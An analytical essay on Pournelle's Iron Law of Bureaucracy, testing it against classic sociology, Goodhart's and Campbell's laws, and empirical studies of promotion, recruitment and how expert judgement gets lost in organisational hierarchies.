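# Pournelle's Iron Law of Bureaucracy and why bureaucracies struggle to apply nuanced metrics

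## What Pournelle's Iron Law says and what it leaves out

The American writer Jerry Pournelle (1933–2017) claimed in his Iron Law of Bureaucracy that every bureaucracy has people who serve its goals and people who serve the bureaucracy itself, and that the second group always gains control. He published the law on his website in the 2000s, with a few examples and no data. It has since become a proverb that people quote when a school, a hospital or a government agency no longer seems to serve its purpose. Many of them are complaining more specifically that the organisation has replaced the judgement of those who know the work with a crude number. Pournelle's text never mentions numbers, so using the law to explain that complaint requires a further argument.

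Pournelle had worked in large organisations. According to UCR Library's *Jerry Pournelle Papers*, the guide to his archive at the University of California, Riverside, he worked in operations research and human factors research (the study of how people and machines work together) and spent the 1960s and early 1970s in the aerospace industry before he turned to writing. He held a doctorate in political science and took part in the Apollo programme at the contractor North American Rockwell. He also took sides in the fields from which he drew his examples. In 1970 he advised a Los Angeles teachers' group that opposed unionisation, and he later helped to found a citizens' council that supplied space policy papers to the Reagan administration. He coined several other laws, including "One user, one CPU". Like them, the Iron Law is a columnist's generalisation from experience, not a research finding,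 despite its sweeping wording.

### The two wordings

Pournelle published one version of the law in his online journal, Chaos Manor, in the week of 3–9 April 2006 (reprinted in SurvivalBlog's *Editors' Quote of the Day*, 2017). It says that any bureaucratic organisation will contain some people who try to advance its real goals and others who "work for the organization itself". In his example from education, the first group is teachers who make sacrifices for children, and the second is union representatives who protect every teacher, including the incompetent. He concluded that in all cases the second group "will always gain control of the organization, and will always write the rules". The journal's letters page for that week has a shorter version with a bleaker ending, in which people dedicated to the goals "have less and less influence, and sometimes are eliminated entirely".

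Pournelle gives the fuller wording on a separate page of the site, dated 11 September 2010. He counts dedicated classroom teachers among the people devoted to an organisation's goals, along with many of NASA's engineers, launch technicians and scientists, and even some agricultural scientists and advisers in the Soviet collective farms. His examples of people devoted to the organisation itself are many school administrators, professors of education and teachers' union officials, and much of the staff at NASA headquarters. He gives no such examples from the Soviet farms. In every case, he writes, the second group "will gain and keep control" of the organisation, write its rules and "control promotions".

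The April 2006 entry does not mention promotions or keeping control. This omission matters because power over promotions is the only thing in any of these texts that could explain how a group stays in charge once it has gained control. This report calls Pournelle's two groups *mission-devoted staff* and *organisation-devoted staff*.

### Three separate claims

The law claims that a bureaucracy contains two kinds of people, that the kind devoted to the organisation itself always wins, and that the winners write the rules and control promotions. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

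Pournelle's division of people into two kinds is shaky, even in his own examples. A union representative who defends an incompetent teacher is doing what the union exists to do, so within the union that person is devoted to the mission. Professors of education mostly work for universities and hold no post in the school system. Whether someone counts as devoted to the organisation therefore depends on where one draws the organisation's boundary. Devotion to the organisation also covers motives that can conflict, such as wanting a safe job, wanting the agency to grow, or believing in its procedures. And plenty of necessary work serves the goals only indirectly, by supporting the organisation. A budget officer at NASA headquarters who wins next year's money from Congress doesn't launch anything, but the launches depend on that money. Most employees presumably have some of both attachments, in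 proportions that shift over a career, whereas Pournelle writes as if each person belonged to only one kind.

The law's boldest claim is that organisation-devoted staff win in every case, since one well-documented exception would refute it. An observer who decides who is organisation-devoted by looking at who holds power can accidentally make the claim true by definition, so a fair test has to classify people before anyone knows who will rise. Pournelle does not explain how organisation-devoted staff get to the top. One plausible explanation is that a launch engineer spends the day on the launch, while a headquarters official spends it on the budgets, committees and appointments that decide who runs the organisation. But this explanation supports only a tendency that allows many exceptions, and whether promotions actually work this way is an empirical question.

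The claim that the people in control write the rules is nearly true by definition, but the claim about promotions is more interesting. If the people at the top choose their successors and prefer people like themselves, a small early advantage can become permanent control, even after the original winners retire. Rules also last, because they still bind staff long after the people who wrote them have left.

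### Measures, targets, rules and standards

Pournelle did not supply the terms needed to discuss the complaint that bureaucracies rely on crude numbers. Suppose an education authority judges a primary school by its pupils' reading test scores.

The average score is a *measure*, a recorded quantity that stands in for something people care about, in this case the children's ability to read. It becomes a *target* when somebody attaches rewards, penalties or permissions to it, as when the authority pays a bonus to every school that averages 70 or more. A *rule* specifies what to do in a particular circumstance, such as "replace the head teacher of any school that averages below 60 two years running". A *standard* names a value or an outcome and leaves the means open, as in "every child should learn to read with understanding". An official can apply the rule about head teachers without knowing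 anything about reading, but has to know what understanding looks like in a seven-year-old to apply the standard.

A *nuanced metric* is an assessment that weighs several considerations and needs someone competent to interpret it in context. An experienced inspector might see an average of 57, learn that a third of the class arrived during the year speaking no English, compare the children's written work from September and June, sit in on some lessons, and conclude that the teaching is good. The same inspector might visit another school with an average of 74 and find that pupils had spent months on practice papers and done very little reading. Both assessments use the test score, which becomes a crude metric only when a rule converts it straight into a decision and nobody who knows the school has the *discretion* (the authority to decide a case on its merits) to intervene.

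### From writing the rules to choosing bad measures

Pournelle's argument stops once staff devoted to the organisation itself are writing the rules. Those rules need not involve measuring anyone's work. Promoting people by seniority doesn't, for example, and neither does requiring a form in triplicate. Four further premises are needed to get from his text to the rule about head teachers.

1. Organisation-devoted staff prefer fixed rules to discretion. They may well, because a rule protects whoever applies it from blame. Yet people who want to hold on to power also gain from discretion over jobs and money, and a published examination takes some of that away from them.
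2. Among fixed rules, they prefer rules that turn on a measure of performance. Pournelle's favourite example points the other way. American teachers' unions have generally fought the use of test scores to judge teachers, which was one of the issues in the Chicago teachers' strike of 2012, and have defended seniority instead.
3. They choose worse measures than they could have chosen, because they do not know, or do not mind, what the measures miss.
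4. Mission-devoted staff in the same posts would choose better ones.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about what mission-devoted staff would do. A gifted and idealistic teacher who rises to run an education authority with 400 schools cannot sit in on lessons in all of them. She still has to decide which schools get help this year, and defend the choice to parents and councillors who have never met the teachers. If she too asks for reading scores, her devotion to the mission has made no difference, and the job explains why she asks for them. Three sociologists had looked for explanations in the job itself long before Pournelle wrote.

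### Weber, Michels and Merton

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought that rules made bureaucracy effective. His widow, Marianne, published his account in *Economy and Society*. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe it as an ideal type, a model that isolates the essential features of a thing. Its core is a disciplined hierarchy of professional public servants who hold their posts on merit, follow rules and treat cases impersonally. According to *The Anthropology of the State*, a reader that includes his essay, Weber expected bureaucratic procedure to spread beyond government into every part of life in a capitalist society.

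Weber's officials are trained experts, and general rules let them handle a stream of cases without fresh instructions for each. In his model, rules and expertise therefore support each other, whereas Pournelle's readers tend to see them as in conflict. Regular disciplinary procedures and secure careers also limit a superior's arbitrary power over subordinates, and Weber (1922), in *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, observed that the governed favour such limits because they want as little domination as possible. Parents who suspect a head teacher of favouritism have a similar reason to like an examination. Weber came closest to Pournelle when he added that these protections help officials become a status group of their own.

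Pournelle's title echoes the "iron law of oligarchy", which the German-born sociologist Robert Michels set out in his 1911 book *Political Parties*. Michels wanted to know why socialist parties and trade unions, which professed democracy most loudly, came to be ruled by a few leaders. The extracts in Michels's *Oligarchy* begin with members who tightly control their delegates. The head of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and the league's representative needed written authority signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Many early English unions chose their delegates by rotation or by lot.

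This ended as organisations grew, because ten thousand members cannot meet and deliberate, and a delegate's work began to require knowledge of law, bookkeeping and public speaking. So the movement trains specialists. The socialist party school in Berlin, which opened in 1906, had 141 students in 1910–11. Of these, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. Ordinary members no longer see what the officials do and have to rely on summary reports. Because nobody else can do the work, the officials become very hard to dismiss. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned their seats after a dispute with their rank and file over a general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three of them.

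Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He was asking whether members control their leaders, whereas Pournelle's law concerns whether goals control the organisation. The two questions overlap in the case of the German Social Democrats, whose small elite, according to the encyclopedia article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, came to treat the party as an end in itself rather than a means to revolution. Pournelle starts with two kinds of people, while Michels started with comrades, some of whom took office and changed, and he put even more weight on the technical need for leaders than on any change in their characters. His leaders also win because they know more than everyone else, which fits badly with the idea that bureaucracies push experts aside. Like Pournelle's law, Michels's leaves little that could count against it, because he drew his cases from movements that suited the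 thesis and usually put it down to a misunderstanding when members did act against their leaders.

*Goal displacement* occurs when following a procedure replaces the purpose of the procedure. The idea comes from a 1940 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it teaches them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires, as a margin of safety. Pensions, seniority and regular pay rises add to the pressure by rewarding officials who never depart from procedure. In time, officials come to value the rules for their own sake. When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, the habits that make the office efficient in general make it useless in that instance.

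Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau decided that the Antarctic voyage had broken his residence, although he had sailed under the American flag, with an American expedition, to a region that Americans had explored and occupied. The story comes from a 1931 newspaper and proves little by itself. The bureau also had a reason for a decision that can look mindless from outside, because treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant settling an international question beyond the bureau's authority.

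Merton considered an explanation rather like Pournelle's, but wrote that attributing officials' resistance to change to vested interests alone would be "much too facile and partly erroneous". He suggested that pride in their craft might matter more. The typical offender in his essay is a conscientious person who has been trained to serve the organisation's goals by following its rules, and who no longer notices the difference between the two. Of the three sociologists, Merton comes closest to the complaint about crude numbers, because he also argued that officials who must sort every case into a category will ignore its peculiarities. But he was writing about how rules in general affect the people who apply them, and did not discuss what happens to a number once people's prospects depend on it.

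### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, took up that problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity which people have observed "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997. Goodhart's own sentence is narrower, because it concerns a correlation that policymakers have noticed and then try to use for control. In the school example, schools with high reading scores tend to teach reading well. That correlation may hold while nothing depends on the scores, and weaken once the authority starts to replace head teachers because of them.

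The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion in a 1976 paper on how to evaluate social programmes. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart was concerned that the authority can no longer learn what it used to from the score. Campbell added that the measured activity itself gets worse, as when a school teaches reading less well than it did before anybody counted. School tests were one of his examples.

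Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's law depends on people's motives towards the organisation. A head teacher who loves the school and believes that closing it would harm the children has a strong reason to drill them for the test. Both laws describe what happens after someone has decided to govern by a measure, but don't explain the decision. An official who accepted both laws might still choose reading scores because 400 schools could supply nothing better by June.

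### The wrong people, or the wrong position

There are then two rival explanations for the authority's rule about head teachers. Pournelle's, with the missing premises filled in, is that officials who care about the authority more than about reading have risen to the top, and they choose measures that are easy to administer and defend. The other is that almost anyone in their position would do the same, because they have too many schools to visit, must give reasons to outsiders, and are penalized for visible mistakes. The authority should promote officials who care more about reading if Pournelle's explanation is right. But if the position is at fault, those officials will disappoint too, and reformers would do more good by changing how many schools each official oversees or what officials must justify to outsiders.

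It is easy to blame an official's character for behaviour that the job produces. In a footnote, Merton cites a study by E. W. Bakke of unemployed men at the Greenwich employment exchange in London, some of whom complained that the clerks looked down on them. Bakke watched the clerks at work and saw little sign of harshness or superiority, only people too hurried for pleasantries. The queue was enough to explain the behaviour that the men had blamed on the clerks' character. A teacher who receives a spreadsheet from the education authority may be making the same mistake about the officials there.

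The opposite mistake is also possible. Merton ended his essay by asking how far bureaucracies select particular personalities and how far they modify the personalities they get, and he cited a French writer who thought that officials were largely people who prized security above everything else. Pournelle has a point if bureaucracies mainly select, but if they mainly modify, the position explains the behavior. Studying the head of the authority only after her promotion can't separate the two, because she would care about the scores either way. Researchers can separate them by following the same people from before their promotion to after it, or by comparing what different kinds of people do in the same job.

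## Who gets promoted and who writes the rules

Most large organisations fill senior posts mainly by promoting their own staff. The kind of person who ends up in charge therefore depends on who applies for promotion, whom the organisation chooses, who stays long enough to compete, and who sets the criteria for the next round. A bias at any of these steps could put staff devoted to the organisation itself in control without anyone planning it, which is the most charitable reading of Pournelle's law.

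### How a small bias compounds

Suppose an agency has 20,000 junior staff, half devoted to its mission and half to the organisation itself, with four levels above them. At each level, the agency promotes 20% of the mission-devoted staff and 30% of the organisation-devoted staff, so the second group is 1.5 times as likely to move up.

| Level | Mission-devoted | Organisation-devoted | Organisation-devoted share |
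|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| After one promotion | 2,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| After two | 400 | 900 | 69% |
| After three | 80 | 270 | 77% |
| After four | 16 | 81 | 84% |

Only the ratio between the promotion rates matters, so rates of 4% and 6% would produce the same shares. Each level multiplies the ratio of organisation-devoted to mission-devoted staff by 1.5, so after four levels it is 1.5⁴, or about five to one. The 1.5 could come from biases that nobody would notice. If organisation-devoted staff are 1.25 times as likely to apply for promotion and 1.2 times as likely to succeed when they do, they are 1.5 times as likely to be promoted.

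The 1.5 ratio is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. With a ratio of 1.1, organisation-devoted staff hold only 59% of the top posts. The starting mix matters as much. If nine in ten recruits are mission-devoted, organisation-devoted staff hold 36% of the top posts at a ratio of 1.5. The example also assumes that everyone joins at the bottom level, that the bias is the same at every level, and that nobody switches between the two groups.

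Even granting all of that, mission-devoted staff hold about one top post in six. If each agency drew its head at random from that group, about one agency in six would have a mission-devoted head. A constant bias is therefore too weak to produce the result Pournelle claims "in every case."

### Who applies

The American economist Anthony Downs examined what officials want in more detail than Pournelle did, and he started from a less hostile position. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he thought it ironic that "bureaucracy" was still mainly a term of scorn when bureaus probably employed over 18% of American workers. His book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) sorts officials into five types. According to *Downs*, an online summary of the book, two types are purely self-interested. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want convenience and security. The other three combine self-interest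 with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, such as developing nuclear submarines; advocates to a broader set of functions or an organisation; and statesmen to society as a whole.

Pournelle's staff who are devoted to the organisation do not match any one of these types. A climber is devoted to a career and will leave for a better job elsewhere, while a conserver mostly wants to be left alone. The advocate is the one devoted to the organisation, and Downs considered advocates' motives partly altruistic. Only the climber has an obvious reason to seek promotion harder than the others. The first step of the selection process therefore depends on whether ambition comes at the expense of the mission.

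Zambia's government had this worry in 2010, when it created the civil service post of community health assistant and set out to recruit two for each of 167 rural communities. Until then, religious groups and charities had supplied much of the community health care, often through volunteers. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One advertised a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, and the other a chance to serve the community. The campaign drew 2,457 applications. Before the selection panels chose anyone, the researchers questioned the 1,585 applicants who came for interviews. They measured prosociality, or concern for others' welfare, by asking whether applicants expected to stay in the community and how much they felt its interests overlapped with their own.

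The career poster attracted people with better exam results (an average score of 24.8 against 23.3), and more of them aimed at higher-ranked jobs (25% against 19%). Their average prosociality was lower (2.34 against 2.51), but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24). There was no gap among the best-qualified applicants. Ashraf and colleagues argue that this is because very able people have better-paid alternatives, so those who still apply for a rural health post must care about the work.

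The selection panels chose mostly from the top of the pool, and the recruits drawn by the career poster did the job better than the other recruits. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of underweight under-fives was 25% lower. All the recruits had learned about the same career prospects during a year of joint training, so the difference came from who had applied. In this post, at least, ambitious applicants served the mission better.

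Money may attract different kinds of applicants, but Ashraf and colleagues cite two earlier studies with contrasting results. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher civil service salaries attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial, whereas Deserranno (2019) found that the prospect of higher earnings put prosocial people off a charity job that combined health promotion with commercial work.

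*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 555 participants worked in teams of three under a manager. Participants first rated how much they wanted to manage, from 1 to 10. In half the groups the keenest person got the job, and in the other half a lottery decided. Each manager then led four different teams, which let the researchers separate the manager's contribution from the skill of the workers. Teams under the keen managers did 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, about the same difference as having a manager whose fluid intelligence was a full standard deviation lower. The keen managers also overestimated their own social skills. The effect is modest, and the experiment measured the desire to be in charge, which is narrower than the desire for a career, and did not measure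 loyalty to an organisation. Still, it suggests that an agency which waits for volunteers will get somewhat worse managers than it could have had.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* describes the appointment of a man named Uhler at the US Steamboat Inspection Service, while politicians were filling the Post Office with thousands of loyalists. Uhler knew nothing of the plan until he received the offer, and no politicians were consulted. It was taken for granted that an expert should run the service.

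### What promotion rewards

The Peter Principle, from a satirical 1969 book, holds that employees rise until they reach a job they are bad at. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested this by following 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. It measured each manager by comparing how much the same subordinates sold under that manager and under others.

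Firms favoured their best sellers for promotion, but these sellers tended to make worse managers. That pattern could mislead, because a weak seller who wins promotion anyway presumably has other strengths. So Benson and colleagues looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be filling many posts that month. Among them too, stronger sellers tended to make worse managers. The researchers estimated that choosing people for their managerial promise would have made the average manager 30% better. An earlier version, Benson, Li and Shue (2018), used a different sample of 214 firms and found that doubling a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by 14.3%. Doubling a new manager's past sales was associated with a 7.5% fall in each subordinate's sales.

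A salesperson who brings in orders resembles Pournelle's launch engineer more than his headquarters official. So these firms promoted the people who were best at front-line work, the opposite of what he predicted, and management still suffered. Similarly, a failing education authority might be managed by people who were once its best teachers, not by people who never cared about teaching.

The firms also had a better guide to managerial talent than sales revenue. Workers who shared credit for sales with many colleagues became better managers, but sharing credit did not consistently help them win promotion. Benson and colleagues suggest that one reason is that workers could easily fake collaboration by adding each other's names to orders, whereas revenue is hard to fake. Promoting by revenue also motivates workers who hope to be promoted and protects the firm from charges of favouritism. If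 these were the firms' reasons, their choice of the cruder measure had nothing to do with devotion to the organisation.

Many public agencies have nothing like the unusually clean measure of front-line success that sales firms have. An agency that cannot tell who is good at the work may promote people for being visible at headquarters, as Pournelle would expect. The two other studies are a little more encouraging. Among 73 of Weidmann and colleagues' participants with usable LinkedIn profiles, scoring one standard deviation higher as a manager in the laboratory was associated with 0.16 more real promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. In Zambia, the panels, which mixed health officials with local residents, did not penalise devotion. Ranking among the top three candidates for skill raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, and ranking among the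 top three for prosociality raised it by 2.5 to 6.6 points, although the lower figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Who stays

People who leave an agency cannot be promoted in it, and the best-known theory of who leaves nearly reverses Pournelle's law. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) modelled a legislature that employs an official for up to two periods. Zealots care about what the policy achieves, while slackers care only about pay and effort. The legislature cannot tell which type it has hired or pay extra for expertise, and can only decide how much discretion to grant.

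The legislature wants the policy outcome to be zero. The outcome is the official's decision plus an unpredictable shock, and only an official who has made the effort to become an expert sees the shock in time to correct for it. Discretion of size *D* lets the official choose any policy between −*D* and *D*. But a zealot's ideal outcome differs from the legislature's, so an expert zealot uses discretion partly to correct for shocks and partly to push policy towards a personal goal.

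Outside jobs pay more than the government in the second period. Slackers therefore leave, and they never bother to become experts, since most of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. An expert zealot will stay if

*V*(expert with more discretion) − *V*(non-expert with less discretion) > *w* − *r* + *zc*

where *V* is the value the zealot puts on the resulting policy, *w* is outside pay, *r* is government pay, *c* is the cost of becoming an expert and *z* is the share of zealots among potential recruits. The last term is there because a departing zealot can hope that a successor will also be a zealot and will do the work instead. Suppose outside pay is higher by 10, expertise costs 5, and 30% of recruits are zealots. The zealot stays if having an expert's say over policy is worth more than 11.5.

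In the model, either nobody becomes an expert and everybody leaves, or only zealots become experts and try to make a career of it. The legislature can't have impartial experts, because only people with a stake in the result are willing to learn the job. Secure tenure helps to keep the zealots, since expertise is worth acquiring only over a long career, whereas critics of bureaucracy often see tenure as protecting idle staff.

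In Pournelle's account, people devoted to the organisation take over and then write the rules. Crude rules come first in Gailmard and Patty's model, where a legislature that replaces judgement with rules removes the one reward that kept the zealots, so they leave. Someone observing years later would see rigid rules and few committed staff in either case, and could easily mistake which came first.

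The result depends heavily on pay. If the government pays more than the outside job, slackers stay too, and Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that nothing in the model then induces them to learn. This may be true of many agencies in places where government jobs pay best. The model also has no hierarchy, so it doesn't cover who gets promoted among those who stay. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) added promotion standards and found that an agency can use them, together with wages, to sort zealots from slackers. The right combination depends on whether private employers also value the expertise.

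Zealots pursue their own view of what the agency should do, a flaw that Pournelle's description of dedicated teachers and engineers leaves out. An inspector who thinks all mining is wicked may be the hardest-working person in a mine safety agency and still serve a different goal from the one in its statute.

There is less evidence than theory about who leaves bureaucracies. Ashraf and colleagues found that the Zambian health workers recruited with the career poster were no more likely to leave their posts than the others. This counts against the idea that careerists soon leave, but it also means that departures did not raise the share of devoted workers.

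### Who sets the criteria for the next round

Favouring their own kind when choosing successors is a weak way for organisation-devoted officials to keep the control that Pournelle's law says they gain. Suppose 84% of senior officials are organisation-devoted and the rest are mission-devoted. Each fills one vacancy from an evenly split pool and is 1.5 times as likely to choose a candidate of their own kind. Organisation-devoted officials then choose organisation-devoted successors 60% of the time, and mission-devoted officials choose them 40% of the time. The organisation-devoted share falls to 57% in the next generation and 51% in the one after.

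The result changes if the majority at the top writes one set of promotion criteria for everyone. If those criteria favour its own kind by 1.5 to 1 at each of the four levels, the majority makes up 84% of the top level in every generation. This is the best argument for Pournelle's emphasis on who writes the rules, because a shared rule applies the majority's preference to promotions that the minority would have decided differently.

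It works equally well for a mission-devoted majority, however, and that group often comes first. Downs held that zealots or advocates dominate every bureau at the start (cited in Campbell, 2013, *A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature*). If they write criteria that favour people like themselves by the same margin, they should keep most of the top posts until organisation-devoted recruits outnumber mission-devoted ones by about five to one.

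Downs thought growth dislodged them. In Campbell's summary, a fast-growing bureau loses its zeal and fills with climbers, while talent rises at first and then slowly declines. Climbers come because a growing bureau has promotions to offer. In *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, Kling explains that conservers take over once growth slows, and recalls that the mortgage company Freddie Mac was full of climbers when he joined it. Older bureaus also accumulate formal rules as they learn from experience.

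On this account, the founders lose control when they need hundreds of new staff within a year and cannot find that many fellow enthusiasts. The dominant type of official changes with the bureau's rate of growth, so no group keeps control permanently, which contradicts Pournelle. The people who write the rules may not be the ones at the top, because managers often leave the drafting to specialists such as compliance staff.

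### Does "in every case" survive?

Pournelle's Iron Law does not hold universally. A constant bias still leaves some agencies run by people devoted to the mission, and whichever group controls the promotion criteria becomes entrenched. Gailmard and Patty describe ordinary conditions under which committed staff stay while others leave. The Zambian panels gave no advantage to candidates who cared less about their neighbours.

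A tendency is still plausible in some agencies, most likely those that pay better than the alternatives, give staff little discretion, and have grown too fast to be selective about recruits. This evidence includes no clean counterexample, which would be an agency where staff classified at entry as devoted to the mission then ran it for a generation. Uhler's appointment comes closest, but it shows only that an expert could get a post in an age of patronage, and an expert isn't necessarily devoted to the agency's mission.

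### Telling the two groups apart

Success cannot identify staff devoted to the organisation, so it seems natural to look at their behaviour in office, most obviously their requests for more money. The American economist William Niskanen built a theory on such requests, first in a 1968 article and then in a 1971 book. In his theory, all officials try to maximise their budgets because salary, prestige and power grow with the department. They can do so because politicians know what they want from the department but not what it costs to produce.

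Suppose a department carries out safety inspections at £100 each. The first is worth £200 to the public, and each further one is worth 10p less than the one before. The department should stop at about 1,000, when another inspection is worth only what it costs. Niskanen's official instead offers the politicians 2,000 inspections for £200,000, which they can only accept or refuse as a whole. The inspections are also worth £200,000 in total, so the politicians lose nothing by accepting, but the last inspections are worth almost nothing and the gain from the earlier ones has gone to pay for them.

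The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, whose article *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* first appeared in 1985, replied that senior officials gain little from most of their department's budget, because much of it goes straight to contractors, other agencies or people on benefits. An official who fights for an increase does all the work for a small share of the reward. In Dunleavy's view, senior officials want interesting work close to ministers, so they reshape their bureaus into small policy units and push routine administration out to other bodies, even if their budgets shrink.

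Neither theory needs two kinds of official, so both are rivals to Pournelle's. They also show why behaviour in office is a poor test of motive. A director who believes in inspections will ask for 2,000 of them as readily as one who wants a bigger department. If Dunleavy is right, a director who gives up staff and money may be doing it to get a more pleasant job. Better evidence would come from choices in which the goal conflicts with the organisation's interests, such as whether to hand a programme to another agency that runs it better.

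Asking people before they have any power avoids the circularity, and Ashraf and colleagues showed that researchers can do it on a large scale. But applicants have a strong reason to sound devoted on the day of a job interview, and a low score for attachment to the community in their measure does not mean that someone is devoted to the health ministry.

The recruits' answers also depended on when they were asked. When they arrived for training, the researchers gave each of them 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. Those who had seen the career poster put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did. Twenty-two months later, the difference had disappeared. The recruits who had seen the service poster now gave career opportunities 27% more weight than before and community service 15% less. They had learned about the career ladder in the meantime,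 so the change may reflect better information about the job more than a change in their values. A researcher who first surveyed the recruits in 2013 would have concluded that the two posters had attracted the same sort of people.

Testing Pournelle's law would mean following such a group through several promotions and recording who left. The Zambian group is a natural candidate, but its members have hardly begun to move into higher posts. By 2019 only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training that leads to those posts, and three of them had received both a place and leave to attend.

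## How expert interpretation drops out of decisions

Suppose the education authority has solved Pournelle's problem, and everyone there cares only about children learning to read. An inspector's judgement of a school still has to pass through several people before it becomes a decision, and most of it can disappear on the way.

### From the classroom to the council meeting

The inspector who visited the school with an average score of 57 concluded that the teaching was good. She had read the children's work, watched a teacher notice that one boy was guessing at words from the pictures, and compared all of it with perhaps 200 other classrooms she had seen. She then wrote a three-page report and gave the school a grade from 1 to 4. The report could mention the new arrivals who spoke no English, but it could not convey the experience of those other classrooms that she had used to judge this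 one.

An area manager receives 40 such reports from five inspectors and can pay for extra help at six of the schools. He has never visited most of them. Experts often disagree, so one inspector may give a 2 where another would give a 3, and the inspectors emphasize different things in their reports. He has to decide by Friday, which is too soon to discuss every school with the inspector who saw it. The reading score is the only entry that means roughly the same thing in all 40 reports, so he ranks the schools by score and reads closely only the reports near the cut-off.

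The director has to defend the authority's decisions in public. She has exempted the school on 57 from the rule about replacing head teachers. A school on 59 has just lost its head teacher under that rule, and at a council meeting one of its parents asks why the other school was exempted. The director answers truthfully that an inspector thought highly of the teaching. This sounds like favouritism to the parent, and the director can't show otherwise because she didn't see the lessons either. The following year she makes no exceptions.

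Each person in this chain passed on what the next person could use, and none of them acted in bad faith or cared too little about reading.

### Soft and hard information

Most of what the inspector knew was *soft information*, which loses its meaning when separated from the person or context it came from. The reading score is *hard information*, which people can record and pass on without loss, and which a stranger can check. The American economist Jeremy Stein used this distinction to explain why big banks that buy small ones tend to cut lending to small businesses, even when the loans are profitable. In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000; revised version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2002), he imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who has come to believe that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking, but can't prove it to a superior. A mortgage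 application is different because the applicant's tax returns look the same to everybody.

In Stein's model, a firm has two divisions with two possible projects each, and four units of capital to divide among them. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. In his example, a good project returns 0.10 on one unit of capital and 0.19 on two, while a bad one returns 0.05 on one unit. A division's manager can find out which projects are good, but this takes effort.

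Suppose first that the divisions are independent firms with two units each. A manager who knows nothing puts one unit into each project and expects a return of 0.15. A manager who has done the research can put both units into the good project whenever there is one of each kind, so the expected return rises to

¼(0.20) + ½(0.19) + ¼(0.10) = 0.17.

The research is worth 0.02.

If a chief executive sits above both managers and can move capital between them, she can't rely on their soft information, because a manager who wants more capital will call both projects good whatever he has found. She has to act on her own rougher impression of each division, and will sometimes take all the capital away from a manager who knew how best to use it. Managers who expect this do less research, so in the model some expert knowledge never reaches the chief executive because nobody acquires it.

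Hard information has the opposite effect. A manager who can prove that both of his projects are good may win extra capital, and one who finds that both are bad can keep quiet. Stein assumes that managers care about the total that their division produces, including the capital itself, so winning another unit matters to them far more than a slightly better return. The value of research to a manager then exceeds

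0.02 + *z*/4,

where *z* is the probability that a manager whose research succeeds can document the result. If he always can, research is worth more than 0.27 to him, at least 13 times as much as before.

Stein then lets managers choose which kind of information to look for. With the same figures, a manager gains from looking for facts he can document even if he is only a tenth as likely to find any, since a tenth of 0.27 is more than 0.02. The firm may lose, because one division's extra capital is taken from the other. Managers end up working hard on reports that are "very well-documented, but ultimately not terribly informative".

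All the managers in this model have the same motives. They want a bigger budget and try to spend whatever they get well, as might a head teacher who believes in her school. They produce excess paperwork because they have to persuade a superior who cannot see what they see. In the model, however, the superior can never learn whose word to trust, while people who have worked together for years often do.

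### Loan files at an Argentine bank

Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied the credit files of all 424 large corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each company, one of 26 loan officers had compiled hard information, mainly its size and financial ratios from its audited accounts. The officer had also visited the company and scored it from 1 to 7 on up to 18 qualities that were more subjective, such as the professionalism of its managers. The bank's credit manual determined which of five levels would make the final decision, and the loan officer had no say in this. Loan officers themselves decided on 113 companies, their immediate superiors on 158, and three higher levels on the rest.

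At the two lower levels, a company whose subjective score from the loan officer was one standard deviation higher received about 50% more credit. Once that score was known, better accounts made almost no difference. At the three higher levels, a company whose objective score was one standard deviation higher received more than twice as much credit, and the loan officer's opinion made almost no difference.

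The bank sent bigger and riskier applications higher up, so this simple comparison could mislead. But the shift remained when Liberti and Mian compared companies the same loan officer assessed, and when they controlled for the 19 characteristics the manual used to assign cases. It was also larger for the most subjective items, such as management quality, than for items an outsider could partly check, such as industry outlook.

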